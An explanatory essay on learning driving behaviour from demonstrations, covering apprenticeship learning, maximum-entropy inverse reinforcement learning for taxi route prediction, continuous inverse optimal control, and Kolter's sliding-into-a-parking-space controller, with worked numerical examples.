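*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) calls the ambiguity of the reward function the main problem with the 2004 method. The ambiguity matters when an engineer reuses the weights in a new situation, because two sets that explained the old drives equally well may produce different paths there. The criticism is too harsh if the aim is only to match the driver on the same task, since the proof does not require the right weights.

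### Five styles on a simulated highway

For the highway experiment, Abbeel and Ng wrote a simulator in which the car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. The controller can steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. It cannot brake, so it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a collision. Five of the features record the car's lane or side of the road, and ten record the distance to the nearest car in its lane.

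One of the two researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles in the simulator for two minutes, producing 1,200 samples per style. The "nice" style put avoiding collisions first and then preferred lanes further to the right. The "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. The "right lane nice" style left the road to avoid cars in the right lane. The "right lane nasty" style drove beside the road and returned to the road to hit cars in the right lane. The "middle lane" style stayed in the middle and ignored all other cars. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each style, and the researchers chose one of the resulting policies by inspection.

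| Style | Driver's time in collision | Learned policy's time in collision | Collision weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.00% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 11.67% | 13.32% | +0.234 |
| Right lane nice | 0.00% | 0.00% | −0.106 |
| Right lane nasty | 6.00% | 5.69% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane | 6.00% | 5.42% | +0.009 |

The learned policies recognisably reproduced each driving style, including the collisions. The algorithm's only standard for good driving came from the demonstrations, so it gave collisions a positive weight when the driver sought them out. The middle-lane driver hit cars only because they were in the way, and the algorithm reproduced those collisions with a weight close to zero.

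Some totals did not match closely. The nasty driver spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane, but the learned policy spent only 32 per cent there. There was no true reward to score the policies against, so the judgement that they captured the styles rests on the totals and on how the driving looked.

Two minutes of driving also contain very little information about rare events. The nice policy was in collision for about one sample in 10,000, or a tenth of a second every 17 minutes. A demonstration of 1,200 samples without a collision cannot show whether the driver's collision rate is lower than that.

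### How Junior planned a path

Junior had already driven itself around car parks in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for robotic cars run by the American defence research agency. *Practical Search Techniques in Path Planning for Autonomous Driving*, by Dolgov, Thrun and colleagues, describes the two-stage planner Junior used.

The first stage uses A*, a standard search method that repeatedly extends the partial path with the lowest total of cost so far and an optimistic estimate of the cost remaining. Ordinary A* moves between the centres of grid cells and produces corners that no car can follow. Junior's version simulates short movements of the car and stores the exact position and heading reached in each cell, so the car can drive the resulting path. Each cell was half a metre wide and covered five degrees of heading, so an area of 160 by 160 metres had more than seven million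 cells.

A good estimate of the remaining cost keeps the search from visiting most of the possible states. One of Junior's two estimates accounted for the car's turning limits but ignored obstacles, and the other did the opposite. In one example, the search expanded 21,515 states using straight-line distance and 1,465 using the first estimate. The first estimate was less useful in a layout with dead ends, where the search expanded 68,730 states. Adding the second estimate reduced that to 10,588.

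Paths from this search can still contain unnecessary swerves. The second stage uses *conjugate gradient*, a method that repeatedly shifts the points of the path in directions that reduce the cost. It stops when small shifts no longer help, so it may miss a better path on the other side of an obstacle. The whole calculation typically took 50 to 300 milliseconds. This speed also helps learning, because the planner must produce new paths every time the algorithm changes the weights.

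### Three styles and seven weights

In the parking study, the cost of a path was a weighted sum of seven terms. Van Laarhoven (2009), in *Apprenticeship Learning for Motion Planning with Application to Parking Lot Navigation*, a student summary, lists them with their formulas:

| Term | What it adds up along the path |
|---|---|
| Forward distance | Distance driven forwards |
| Reverse distance | Distance driven backwards |
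| Direction changes | Switches between forward and reverse |
| Off-road distance | Distance driven off the road |
| Distance from the lane | How far the car is from the lanes on a map |
| Misalignment | The angle between the car and the nearest lane |
| Smoothness | Changes in length or direction between successive steps |

People had to draw the map of lanes by hand. The misalignment term is $\sin^2(2(\theta-\alpha))$, where $\theta$ is the car's heading and $\alpha$ is the lane's direction. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the two differ by 45 degrees and is zero when they differ by 90 or 180, so there is no misalignment penalty for crossing a lane at right angles or driving the wrong way along it.

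According to van Laarhoven, the lane distance, misalignment and smoothness terms depend too much on fine details of the path for the grid search to handle. The first stage therefore leaves them out and chooses the rough route using only the other four.

A human drove Junior in three assigned styles while its sensors recorded the path. The driver kept to the roads as far as possible in the "nice" style, could leave them in the "sloppy" style, and could drive in reverse in the "backward" style. Abbeel and colleagues recorded five demonstrations of each style, learned the weights from four, and used those weights to plan a path for the fifth. The learner compared the cost totals of the planned and driven paths because, as Van Laarhoven explains, there may be two equally good ways around an obstacle, and comparing the paths point by point would treat one of them as a large error.

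A hypothetical example shows how the weights can produce different driving styles. If we ignore the other five terms, imagine that the car can reach its goal by reversing for 10 units of distance or driving forwards for 60. With a weight of 1 for forward distance and 100 for reverse distance, the weighted distance is 1,000 for reversing and 60 for the forward detour, so the planner takes the detour. With a weight of 1 for both, the weighted distances are 10 and 60, so the planner reverses. It has no preference for either direction in this case and takes the shorter path.

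If none of the training drives included any reversing, a reverse weight of 200 would explain them as well as one of 100.

Van Laarhoven writes that the learned weights produced paths very similar to the driver's in all three styles. The two-stage planner could still differ from a driver's habits on the terms its first stage ignores.

For example, if the first stage picks a route that cuts diagonally across the parking lot, the second stage can shift the path a little but cannot switch to a different route. The learning algorithm's guarantee assumes a planner that finds the best policy for any weights, and this planner does not always find it.

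Van Laarhoven also notes that there is no good way to measure the quality of a path, and he doubts that seven terms and five drives per style reveal much about larger problems. With many more terms, he expects the learner would fit chance details of the few recorded drives.

The human driver stayed in control throughout the data collection, and the held-out tests compared planned paths with the ones the driver took. Junior did not drive the learned paths by itself. Given its performance in the Urban Challenge, it could probably have followed them, but the study provides no evidence about what passengers or other drivers would have thought of its driving.

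### Keeping collisions out of the learning

The planner also had to avoid collisions and keep every turn within the car's turning radius. Abbeel and colleagues gave both requirements a large fixed weight that the demonstrations could not change. This is the most important difference from the highway experiment, in which the algorithm could learn to seek collisions. A reckless demonstrator might teach Junior to drive across the grass, but could not reduce the penalty for hitting a parked car.

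The car determines the turning radius, so there is no driver preference to learn. Avoiding collisions is a preference, but ordinary demonstrations give only a lower limit on its strength. If a driver never hits anything, we can infer only that she prefers the detours she made to a collision. Finding an upper limit would require a recording of a driver who accepted a collision to save distance.

The highway weights show why a lower limit is not enough. In the "nice" policy, the penalty for a moment in collision was only about 2.4 times the reward for a moment in the right lane. On those two weights alone, a quarter of a second in the right lane would offset a tenth of a second in collision. The policy still avoided nearly all collisions in the simulator, but nobody would want a real car to make that trade in different traffic.

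Even with a large penalty, though, the planner can choose a path that enters the safety margin around an obstacle. In the version that Dolgov and colleagues describe, a point on the path that is $x$ metres inside the margin adds a cost of $W x^2$. Suppose moving closer to the obstacle reduces other costs by $g$ units per metre. The total $Wx^2 - gx$ is smallest at $x = g/(2W)$, so the second stage always moves the path some distance into the margin if doing so reduces the other costs. With $W = 1{,}000$ and $g = 10$, this distance is 5 millimetres. If learning made the other weights a hundred times larger, $g$ would be 1,000 and the car would go half a metre into the margin. $W$ is fixed, so it has to be large compared with any weights the learner might produce. The margin is also the same around a kerb as around a child, because the formula uses only the distance to the nearest obstacle.

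A recent planner separates learned preferences from safety rules more strictly. In *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, Morales and Ferreri (2026) recorded 409 minutes of driving by ten pairs of people in powered chairs to learn how two passengers ride together while talking. Their planner generates candidate movements for both vehicles and scores them with learned weights. *TreeIRL* (2025) describes a similar approach in DriveIRL, an earlier system for cars that uses a learned reward function to pick the best of several proposed trajectories.

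In Morales and Ferreri's system, the best-scoring movement must also pass a separate test, regardless of the learned weights. The first half-second of the movement must be clear of walls and objects, and the vehicle must then be able to brake to a stop without touching anything. If no candidate passes, the vehicle stops.

In 48 simulated runs with the final version, neither vehicle entered a wall or a cone by more than 25 millimetres, the threshold for counting a contact. Morales and Ferreri say that 48 runs are too few to establish small failure rates. In one earlier version, a check measured clearance from points near the vehicle's centre and reported free space when a corner of the body was already inside a wall. In another, a software queue delayed the obstacle data by several seconds, and the vehicles drove into cones that were not yet in the planner's data. In both cases, the rule was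 fixed and correct but relied on wrong information.

Morales and Ferreri changed several of the learned weights by hand after the fitting, because a method that scores single moments could not detect problems that build up during a run, such as the vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place. The drivers had alternated between two formations, with the chairs about 0.65 metres apart sideways in one and 1.41 metres apart in the other. The cost function allowed only one preferred distance, and the planner settled at about 1.16 metres, which was typical of neither formation. The planner still kept the passengers in a good position for conversation more of the time than the drivers had, so not matching their spacing may have done no harm.

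Engineers can only fix the safety rules in advance if they can list them, so some researchers try to learn the rules as well. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, consider tasks where the rewards are visible but the constraints are not. Their method learns from safe demonstrations which actions are promising, weighing the expected reward against an estimate of how safe each state is. *DRIVE* (2025) learns soft constraints from expert driving and passes them to an optimiser that plans the trajectory.

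Such methods could pick up a rule nobody thought to write down, such as leaving extra room beside a school gate. But a driver who never enters an area may be avoiding a danger or may have had no reason to go there, and safe demonstrations alone look the same in both cases. A takeover from the automatic system is more direct evidence, because it shows that the driver would not accept the system's plan. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* describes "Lesson Learning", a framework that uses these takeovers to refine the safety constraints step by step, though it can learn only from mistakes the driver notices in time.

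## Modelling taxi drivers' route choices as probabilities

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm matches a driver's feature totals, but these totals don't determine how often she takes each route. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, on which it drives in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges.

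Real drivers are also inconsistent. The same paper cites an earlier study in which only 35 per cent of 2,517 routes taken by 102 drivers were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places. No route got more than eight votes in any of six situations, such as rush hour or fresh snow, and 15 students changed their choice with the situation. A learner that looks for weights under which every recorded route is the best can often succeed only by making the routes equally good.

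### The least committed distribution

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) instead gave every possible route a probability. Suppose a driver can choose between three routes that cross zero, one and two bridges respectively, and she averages one bridge per trip. She might always take the one-bridge route, alternate between the other two, or take each route a third of the time. All three patterns match her average, but the first two rule out routes she may well use.

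The principle of maximum entropy, which Jaynes proposed in 1957, is to choose the pattern that assumes the least beyond the data. *Entropy*, $-\sum_i P_i\log P_i$, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is 0 if the driver always takes one route, 0.69 if she alternates between two, and 1.10 if she uses all three equally. The principle selects equal use of all three because that pattern has the highest entropy.

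In general, let $f_i$ be the feature totals of route $i$ and $\tilde f$ the driver's average totals. We want the probabilities $P_i$ with the greatest entropy that satisfy $\sum_i P_i f_i = \tilde f$ and add up to 1. The standard method gives each constraint a multiplier, here $\theta$ for the features and $\lambda$ for the sum, and sets the derivative with respect to each $P_i$ to zero:

$$-\log P_i - 1 + \theta\cdot f_i + \lambda = 0 .$$

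Solving for $P_i$ gives

$$P_i = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_i}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_j e^{\theta\cdot f_j}.$$

The multipliers $\theta$ act as reward weights, and $\theta\cdot f_i$ is the total reward of route $i$. A route's probability is therefore proportional to the exponential of its reward, or equivalently of its negative cost. The *partition function* $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

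### Two routes

As an invented example, let a minute of driving cost 0.5 and a hard left turn 0.2. Route A takes 10 minutes and has two hard left turns, so it costs 5.4. Route B takes 12 minutes and has none, so it costs 6.0. The probability of route A is

$$P(A)=\frac{e^{-5.4}}{e^{-5.4}+e^{-6.0}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.6}}\approx 0.65 .$$

The probabilities depend only on the difference in cost between the routes. If route A's cost were lower by 2, its probability would be 88 per cent, and if it were lower by 5, more than 99 per cent. A two-minute detour is therefore just as unlikely on a five-minute trip as on an hour's drive if nothing else differs, though people may not behave this way.

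Doubling every weight would leave the best route unchanged but raise route A's probability from 65 to 77 per cent. The overall size of the weights therefore represents how consistently the driver picks the best route.

### Why learning needs repeated planning

To fit the weights, the learner maximises the probability of the recorded routes. Their average log probability is $L(\theta)=\theta\cdot\tilde f-\log Z(\theta)$, and its gradient is the difference between the observed and expected features:

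$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_i P_i f_i .$$

Suppose the drivers took route A on only 40 per cent of their trips, averaging 0.8 hard left turns and 11.2 minutes per trip. The model predicts averages of 1.29 turns and 10.71 minutes, so the learner raises the penalty for each turn and lowers the penalty for each minute. After one step of size 0.2, the penalties are about 0.30 per turn and 0.40 per minute, and the probability of route A falls to 55 per cent. Further steps bring it to 40 per cent.

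At that point, the penalty weight for a turn is about 0.20 higher than for a minute. Maximum entropy determines the route probabilities but not always the weights. Here, any pair of weights with this difference fits the data equally well, so the learner needs trips between other places to narrow them down.

Each step requires new expected totals, because changing a weight changes the probability of every route. A real city has too many routes to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination and computes, for each road segment, the sum of $e^{-\text{cost}}$ over all the ways of finishing the trip. A similar pass forwards from the origin does the same for all the ways of reaching each segment. Combining the two sums gives the expected number of times a driver uses each segment. The algorithm has to repeat both passes for every destination and every new set of weights.

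The sum can also be infinite if the cost of driving in circles is too low. Suppose a driver can return to the same junction by either of two loops, each with a cost of 0.5. Every extra lap doubles the number of routes but multiplies the weight of each by 0.61, so their total weight grows with each lap. For learning, Ziebart and colleagues considered only a fixed set of reasonably good paths, which saved time and limited such loops.

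In deterministic problems, where each action has only one possible result, the learner cannot get stuck in an inferior local optimum. Road networks fit this description well, since a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left.

### The taxis of Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues put GPS loggers in the taxis of 25 Yellow Cab drivers for 12 weeks. The drivers had between one month and 40 years of experience, with a median of nine years. Together they drove more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours. The loggers recorded a position every 6 to 10 seconds, and a program matched these positions to a map of over 300,000 road segments and divided them into about 13,000 trips. Some of the divisions were probably wrong, because a stop to let out a passenger can look like a wait at a traffic light.

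In this model, an action is a move from one road segment to the next. The model does not represent steering angle, pedals or lane position, so it can predict a driver's route, such as which bridge she will cross, but not how she will control the car. Its 22 features are the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed category and on roads with each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind.

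The researchers discarded about 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403, giving each model the true origin and destination.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, from road speeds | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
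| Action-based model | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Cheapest route with the action-based model's weights | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

*Maximum margin planning* looks for weights that make the recorded route score better than every alternative by a margin, which works poorly if the driver is inconsistent. The action-based model from *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* gives each turn a probability based on the best route that follows it. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first street. The action-based model splits the probability equally at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each, whereas the maximum entropy model gives each route a third.

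The maximum-entropy model's gain over the action-based model was small, only one and a half percentage points of distance. The difference in probabilities was larger. The average log probability of a driver's route was −6.85 with maximum entropy and −7.91 with the action-based model. If these are natural logarithms, the maximum-entropy model gave a typical route nearly three times the probability, though still only about one chance in a thousand. Even a good model cannot give an exact route a high probability, because it must divide the probability among many nearly identical routes.

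In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, the group trained on 80 per cent of the trips and added the time of day, live traffic reports and a separate cost for each road segment. The average match rose to 82.6 per cent of the distance, and the match was at least 90 per cent for 61.0 per cent of trips. The fastest-route method scored almost the same as before on these two measures, at 72.5 and 44.0 per cent, so the new test trips were probably not much easier. The results do not show how much of the improvement came from the extra data and how much from the extra features.

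The model also correctly predicted 93.2 per cent of turns at junctions with more than one option, compared with 86.2 per cent for the best model that counted past turns. The counting models were less accurate with more precise destinations, because few recorded trips had gone to the same place. The maximum-entropy model uses the same weights for all destinations, so it can predict the route to a destination that none of the recorded trips reached.

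If the destination is unknown, *Bayes' rule* gives the probability of each candidate from how likely it was beforehand and how well it explains the route so far. In an invented example, the airport and the stadium are equally likely at the start and, for simplicity, one cost represents all the routes between two places. The driver's first few turns reduce the remaining cost to the airport from 10 to 8 but raise the remaining cost to the stadium from 6 to 6.5. The odds in favour of the airport are then $e^{2}/e^{-0.5}$, or about 12 to 1.

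On 1,881 withheld trips, the predicted destination was 6.7 kilometres off after a tenth of the trip and 3.3 kilometres off after nine tenths. Predestination, an earlier system that assumes drivers take efficient routes, was off by 7.7 and 3.7 kilometres at the same points, using its best version at each, but it was slightly more accurate after 60 per cent of the trip.

### Route choice on a global scale

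*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied the same kind of model to a worldwide network of about 200 million road segments, using 110 million routes for training. The final model's best route exactly matched the driver's on 49.6 per cent of trips, compared with 42.8 per cent for a hand-tuned planner and 38.9 per cent for the fastest route. The drivers were using the app's navigation, so some routes may have matched because the drivers were following its directions.

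To reduce the computation needed for planning, the Google researchers considered all possible paths for the next ten road segments and only the best path after that. This method trained 70 per cent faster than full maximum entropy. In tests on nine metropolitan areas with the richest reward function, it predicted the exact route 50.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50.1 per cent for maximum entropy and 49.9 per cent for a Bayesian method. The reward function affected accuracy more than the choice between these methods did, since replacing maximum entropy's simple linear function with the richest one raised its accuracy from 45.2 to 50.1 per cent.

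The most detailed reward function included a separate value for every road segment. In Nottingham, one of these values cancelled a penalty on a road that the map wrongly marked as private because it had a gate. Drivers knew the gate never closed, so the learned value corrected an error in the map rather than showing a preference for roads with gates.

Transport researchers use a closely related model, *recursive logit*, in which the traveller chooses one link at a time and each link's value has a fixed part and a random part (*Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis*, 2025). In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) show that this model gives the same path probabilities as maximum entropy under certain assumptions. They warn that a model can match today's routes without predicting how drivers would respond to a toll or a road closure, and they found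 little evidence from actual interventions. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) reports that most learned route models do not try to recover how undesirable a driver finds each road.

### From roads to steering and pedals

A route planner can add up the paths through a road network, but the sum is harder for car control because a driver can vary the steering and pedals continuously. Dividing these variables into a grid does not help much, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) avoids the full sum by considering only small changes to the recorded drive.

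They approximated the total reward near the demonstration with a quadratic function, which turns the maximum-entropy distribution into a Gaussian. For a single control input, let $g$ be the slope of the total reward at the driver's input and $h$ its curvature, which is negative near a peak. The approximate log probability is

$$L=\frac{g^2}{2h}+\frac12\log(-h)-\frac12\log 2\pi .$$

With $h=-4$, the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.5. If $g=0$, the driver's input is at the peak. If $g=4$, the peak is one unit, or two standard deviations, away, and the density at the driver's input is 14 per cent of its peak value. The learner therefore favours reward functions with a sharp peak close to the driver's input.

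This only requires the driver to be *locally* optimal, meaning that no small change would improve the drive. A driver who takes every bend perfectly on a badly chosen route still provides useful data. But the learner ignores any evidence in her choice of that route over very different ones. The features must also change smoothly with the state and controls, which makes a sudden event such as crossing a kerb hard to represent.

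Levine and Koltun tested the method on 13-second human demonstrations in a driving simulator with continuous control of the accelerator, brakes and steering. The features were speed, distance from the lane centre and position relative to other cars. They compared the learned driving with withheld demonstrations that began in the same states, and counted the total time spent within two car lengths of another car:

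| Style | Driver | Average speed | Close behind | Close in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Human | 158.2 km/h | 3.5 s | 16.7 s |
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 km/h | 3.5 s | 12.5 s |
| Evasive | Human | 149.5 km/h | 4.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 km/h | 7.2 s | 3.7 s |
| Tailgater | Human | 115.3 km/h | 99.5 s | 7.0 s |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 km/h | 111.0 s | 0.0 s |

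The learned styles were recognisable, and the learned aggressive driver's speed matched the human's almost exactly. But the learned tailgater drove 18 kilometres per hour slower than the human, and the learned evasive driver spent 60 per cent longer close behind other cars than the human did. As in Abbeel and Ng's highway experiment, there was no true reward function to compare with the learned one.

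### Predicting and simulating other road users

An automated car can use a reward function learned from human drivers to predict what the cars around it will do. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), some methods learn a different reward function for each driving style, while others learn one for the driver's intention, such as changing lanes, and another for the path that carries it out. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* describes a planner that infers a personalised cost function from the car's own driver while the car is in use.

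*HAD-Gen* (2025) uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to create varied, human-like drivers for simulated traffic. It rates the risk of a driving style from the time gap to the car in front and the time until the two would collide at their current speeds. It then learns reward weights from human trajectories. Because summing over every possible trajectory is impractical, it approximates the partition function with a limited number generated from the same starting state. The gradient is again the human's features minus the average features of the alternatives.

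The weights then depend on which alternatives the program generates. If every generated trajectory brakes harder than the driver did, almost any penalty on hard braking will favor the driver's trajectory. To estimate how much the driver was willing to give up for a smooth stop, the program needs some alternatives that brake about as gently as the driver did, or more gently.

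## Sliding a car sideways into a parking space

Junior's parking planner could assume that the car goes where its wheels point, which is nearly true at parking speeds. In *A probabilistic approach to mixed open-loop and closed-loop control*, Kolter, Plagemann and colleagues (2010) had the same car perform a manoeuvre in which this assumption fails. Junior accelerated in reverse to 25 miles per hour (about 11 metres per second), braked hard while turning the steering wheel, and skidded sideways into a narrow space between cones. Romero, reporting on the experiment for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes a 180-degree skid.

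According to Kolter's doctoral thesis, *Learning and Control with Inaccurate Models* (2010), a human driver first put the car into an extreme slide to see where it ended up, without aiming for a particular spot. The group used this recording as the target trajectory and set out cones where neighbouring cars would have stood. Junior's task was to repeat the slide accurately, so the driver never had to show that he could park this way.

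### Why feedback and replay each fail

Junior already had an LQR controller for ordinary driving, which worked at up to 70 miles per hour forwards and 30 in reverse. Despite considerable effort, the group could not make it perform the slide, because its dynamics model was wrong once the tyres lost their grip.

A tyre produces sideways force when it travels in a slightly different direction from the one it points in. The angle between these directions is the *slip angle*. *Race to Recovery* (Ilie, Cabral and Givigi, 2026) explains that the force rises in proportion to the slip angle at first, peaks near the limit of friction, and falls as the tyre begins to slide. Turning the wheel further therefore gives more sideways force in ordinary driving, but in a skid it may give no more, or even less.

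Hard braking adds to the problem, because friction limits the tyre's total force in all directions. If the limit is $\mu F_z$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $F_z$ the load on the tyre, a braking force $F_x$ leaves at most

$$F_y = \sqrt{(\mu F_z)^2 - F_x^2}$$

for turning. Braking with 80 per cent of the available grip leaves 60 per cent for turning, and braking with 99 per cent leaves only 14 per cent.

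The driving model for the parking experiment came from about two minutes of ordinary driving. With feedback alone, Junior followed the target accurately while reversing. Once it began to skid, its corrections for small errors produced a movement completely different from the target.

Replaying the driver's inputs avoids these harmful corrections. Kolter noticed that many systems are "remarkably deterministic over short periods of time", even when they are hard to model. A car that starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs skids in nearly the same way, even though nobody can predict what it would do with different inputs.

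But replay also leaves errors in the approach uncorrected. A heading error of 2 degrees puts the car 1.4 metres to one side after 40 metres. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, a car sliding to a stop from 25 miles per hour travels about 8 metres, and starting 1 mile per hour faster adds 65 centimetres. In the group's test, replay produced a reasonable slide, but the car ended in the cones.

### Estimating how wrong each prediction is

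The group's solution was to combine the driving model with a very simple model of replay. Let $\delta s_t$ be the car's deviation from the recorded state at step $t$, and $\delta u_t$ the controller's change to the recorded inputs. The replay model is

$$\delta s_{t+1} = \rho\,\delta s_t + \text{noise}.$$

The group set $\rho$ to 1, so a car half a metre to the left of the recorded path should still be half a metre to the left at the next step. The prediction does not include the change in inputs because one recording shows only how the car responded to the inputs the driver used.

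Both models need a variance. For the driving model, Kolter and colleagues estimated it by squaring the model's prediction errors at each moment of the slide and averaging them over a short window. The variance could depend on time alone because the car should always be close to the recorded state for that moment. The Stanford helicopter group had used errors at each stage of a manoeuvre to build more accurate local models, whereas Kolter and colleagues used them to decide how much weight to give a model that remained inaccurate.

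For the replay model, they assumed that the variance grows as the car departs from the recording:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{replay}} = \alpha\lVert\delta u\rVert^2 + \beta\lVert\delta s\rVert^2 + c .$$

They ran the recorded inputs again from a slightly different starting point, measured how the two runs diverged, and fitted the three coefficients by least squares. Two runs with the same inputs contain almost no information about $\alpha$, even though it determines how much weight replay loses when the controller changes the inputs. The formula also assumes the slide is equally repeatable at every stage.

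### From feedback to replay without a switch

The program combines the two predictions by weighting each by the inverse of its variance, as in the earlier example of the car and the wall. It then applies LQR to the combined model. The real calculation uses matrices, but a single number is enough to show how it works.

Suppose the car's deviation from its path is $e$ metres and, in the driving model, a steering change of size $u$ shifts the car by $u$ metres before the next step. The driving model then predicts $e+u$, and the replay model predicts $e$. All the variances here are invented. During the approach, the driving model's variance is 0.01 and the replay model's is 0.04, so the weights are 80 and 20 per cent. The combined prediction is

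$$0.8(e+u) + 0.2e = e + 0.8u .$$

If the car is one metre off and the controller minimises the squared deviation at the next step plus $u^2$, the best correction is $u = -0.8/(0.8^2+1)$, or about −0.49.

In the skid, the driving model's variance rises to 4 while the replay model's stays at 0.04, so the driving model gets only 1 per cent of the weight. The combined prediction is then $e+0.01u$, and the best correction is about −0.01. The car is still a metre off its path, but the controller leaves the recorded inputs almost unchanged because the combined model predicts that changing them would have almost no effect. The controller moves towards replay as the driving model's errors grow, so nobody has to specify when replay should begin.

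This depends on penalizing control changes. Without a penalty, LQR would make a correction of −100 to compensate for the weak predicted effect of control changes.

The program also has to estimate how far the car is likely to be from the recorded path. Replay looks most reliable exactly on the path, so using its variance there would give it too much weight. The program instead predicts a spread of likely deviations at each step and averages each model's variance over that spread. For a single number, the variance $\Gamma_t$ of these deviations changes according to

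$$\Gamma_{t+1} = (A_t-B_tK_t)^2\,\Gamma_t + \bar\sigma_t^2,$$

where $A_t$ and $B_t$ describe the combined model, $K_t$ is the feedback gain and $\bar\sigma_t^2$ is the combined variance. With the numbers above, feedback would hold the standard deviation at about 11 centimetres during the approach. In the skid, the errors would accumulate and raise it to about 46 centimetres after five steps. The gains depend on the weights, the weights on the spread, and the spread on the gains, so the program repeats the calculation until all three settle.

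Romero writes that the car determined for itself when to switch. But the algorithm Kolter describes computes the gains for every step of the planned trajectory from the expected deviations. If the car enters the skid much further off course than expected, it still largely replays the recording because it uses those same gains.

### How well the combination worked

*A Probabilistic Approach to Mixed Open-loop and Closed-loop Control* reports that the method repeatedly placed the car within about 2 feet (60 centimetres) of the desired location. Kolter plots runs with about that error but does not give the number of attempts or a success rate. The experiment shows that the manoeuvre was repeatable on that car, but not how often it would fail.

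He also tested the method in simulation on a cart with a freely swinging pole. The controller had to balance the pole upright, swing it through a full circle while moving the cart, and balance it again. Its model was fairly accurate near the upright position but poor during the swing. The costs below are averages over 100 runs:

| Method | Result with Junior | Cost in the pole simulation |
|---|---|---|
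| Feedback with the inaccurate model | Accurate approach, wrong skid | 96,191 |
| Replay alone | Reasonable skid, ending in the cones | 67,664 |
| Switch at hand-chosen moments | No result reported | 73.9 |
| Combination by variance | About 2 feet from the target | 33.5 |
| Feedback with the true model | No such model available | 18.0 |

Even with the best switching times found by exhaustive search, the hand-tuned controller's value on the cost function was more than twice that of the combination. But the simulator supplied the exact variances, so this test did not include the errors from estimating them on a real car.

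Kolter also tried to improve the inaccurate model by fitting a Gaussian process to the recorded trajectory. The resulting controller did no better than feedback with the original model. One recording contains little information about how the system responds to other inputs, and a feedback controller needs that information.

### What has to stay the same

Replay depends on the car, its tyres and the ground behaving as they did in the demonstration. If the friction coefficient fell by 10 per cent, from 0.8 to 0.72, a slide from 25 miles per hour would be about 3 feet longer, which is more than the 2-foot error the group reported. The estimated variances come from runs under the original conditions, so they would not show the problem in advance. The program would still give replay most of the weight in the skid and repeat inputs that no longer suited the surface.

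The space also has to be empty, because the cost function includes only deviations from the target and changes to the inputs, with no term for people or other cars. Adding such a term would help before the skid but much less during it. At a friction coefficient of 0.8, the car takes about 1.4 seconds to slide to a stop from 25 miles per hour, and its tyres have little grip left for changing course. Any check that the path is clear would therefore have to happen before the skid and allow for someone moving into the space afterwards.

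Kolter considers the method's main drawback to be that it needs a suitable demonstration. The algorithm cannot produce a new slide in conditions that the driving model predicts poorly. On flat, uniform ground, engineers could probably move the whole recorded path to another parking space, but a different kind of slide would need another recording. If neither model is reliable, the program still divides the weight between them, and Kolter expects that the resulting behaviour will almost certainly fail.

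### Keeping control during a longer slide

Replay suits the parking manoeuvre partly because the skid is short and ends with the car at rest. In a *drift*, the driver keeps the car sliding with the throttle and steering, and small errors tend to grow. If they grow by 5 per cent every tenth of a second, so that $\rho$ is 1.05 instead of 1, an error of 10 centimetres doubles in 1.4 seconds and reaches 13 metres after 10 seconds. A long drift therefore needs feedback based on a model that represents sliding tyres.

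A separate Stanford group took this approach with MARTY, an electric DeLorean, which attempted a kilometre-long drifting course marked with cones (Stanford News, 2019). Werner, Heintzenberg and colleagues adapted MARTY's controller to a production Mercedes-AMG with a combustion engine (*Drifting in the Future*, 2026). The car held circular and figure-of-eight drifts on mixed wet, damp and dry ground, with a lateral error of at most 1.1 metres.

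The main change was to allow for the car's slow response. Its steering lagged behind commands by 140 milliseconds and its engine torque by 280. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels almost 4 metres in 280 milliseconds. Werner and colleagues fitted models of both delays to measured data. They used these models to predict the car's state 170 milliseconds ahead and computed each command for that state. The controller is mostly physics-based, with some fitted parts. Werner and colleagues note that most published work on learned drift controllers is still confined to simulation.

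Ilie and colleagues tested a learned policy on a physical car, though only at one-tenth scale. They used reinforcement learning, without demonstrations, to train the policy to race, which taught it to drift. They then trained it to recover from a loss of control. Across 294 simulated starting states, it made 186.8 per cent more recoveries than a standard path-following controller. It also outperformed a policy trained only on recovery. They ran the physical car 179 times from three starting states. From a hard state where the standard controller always failed, the learned policy recovered half the time.

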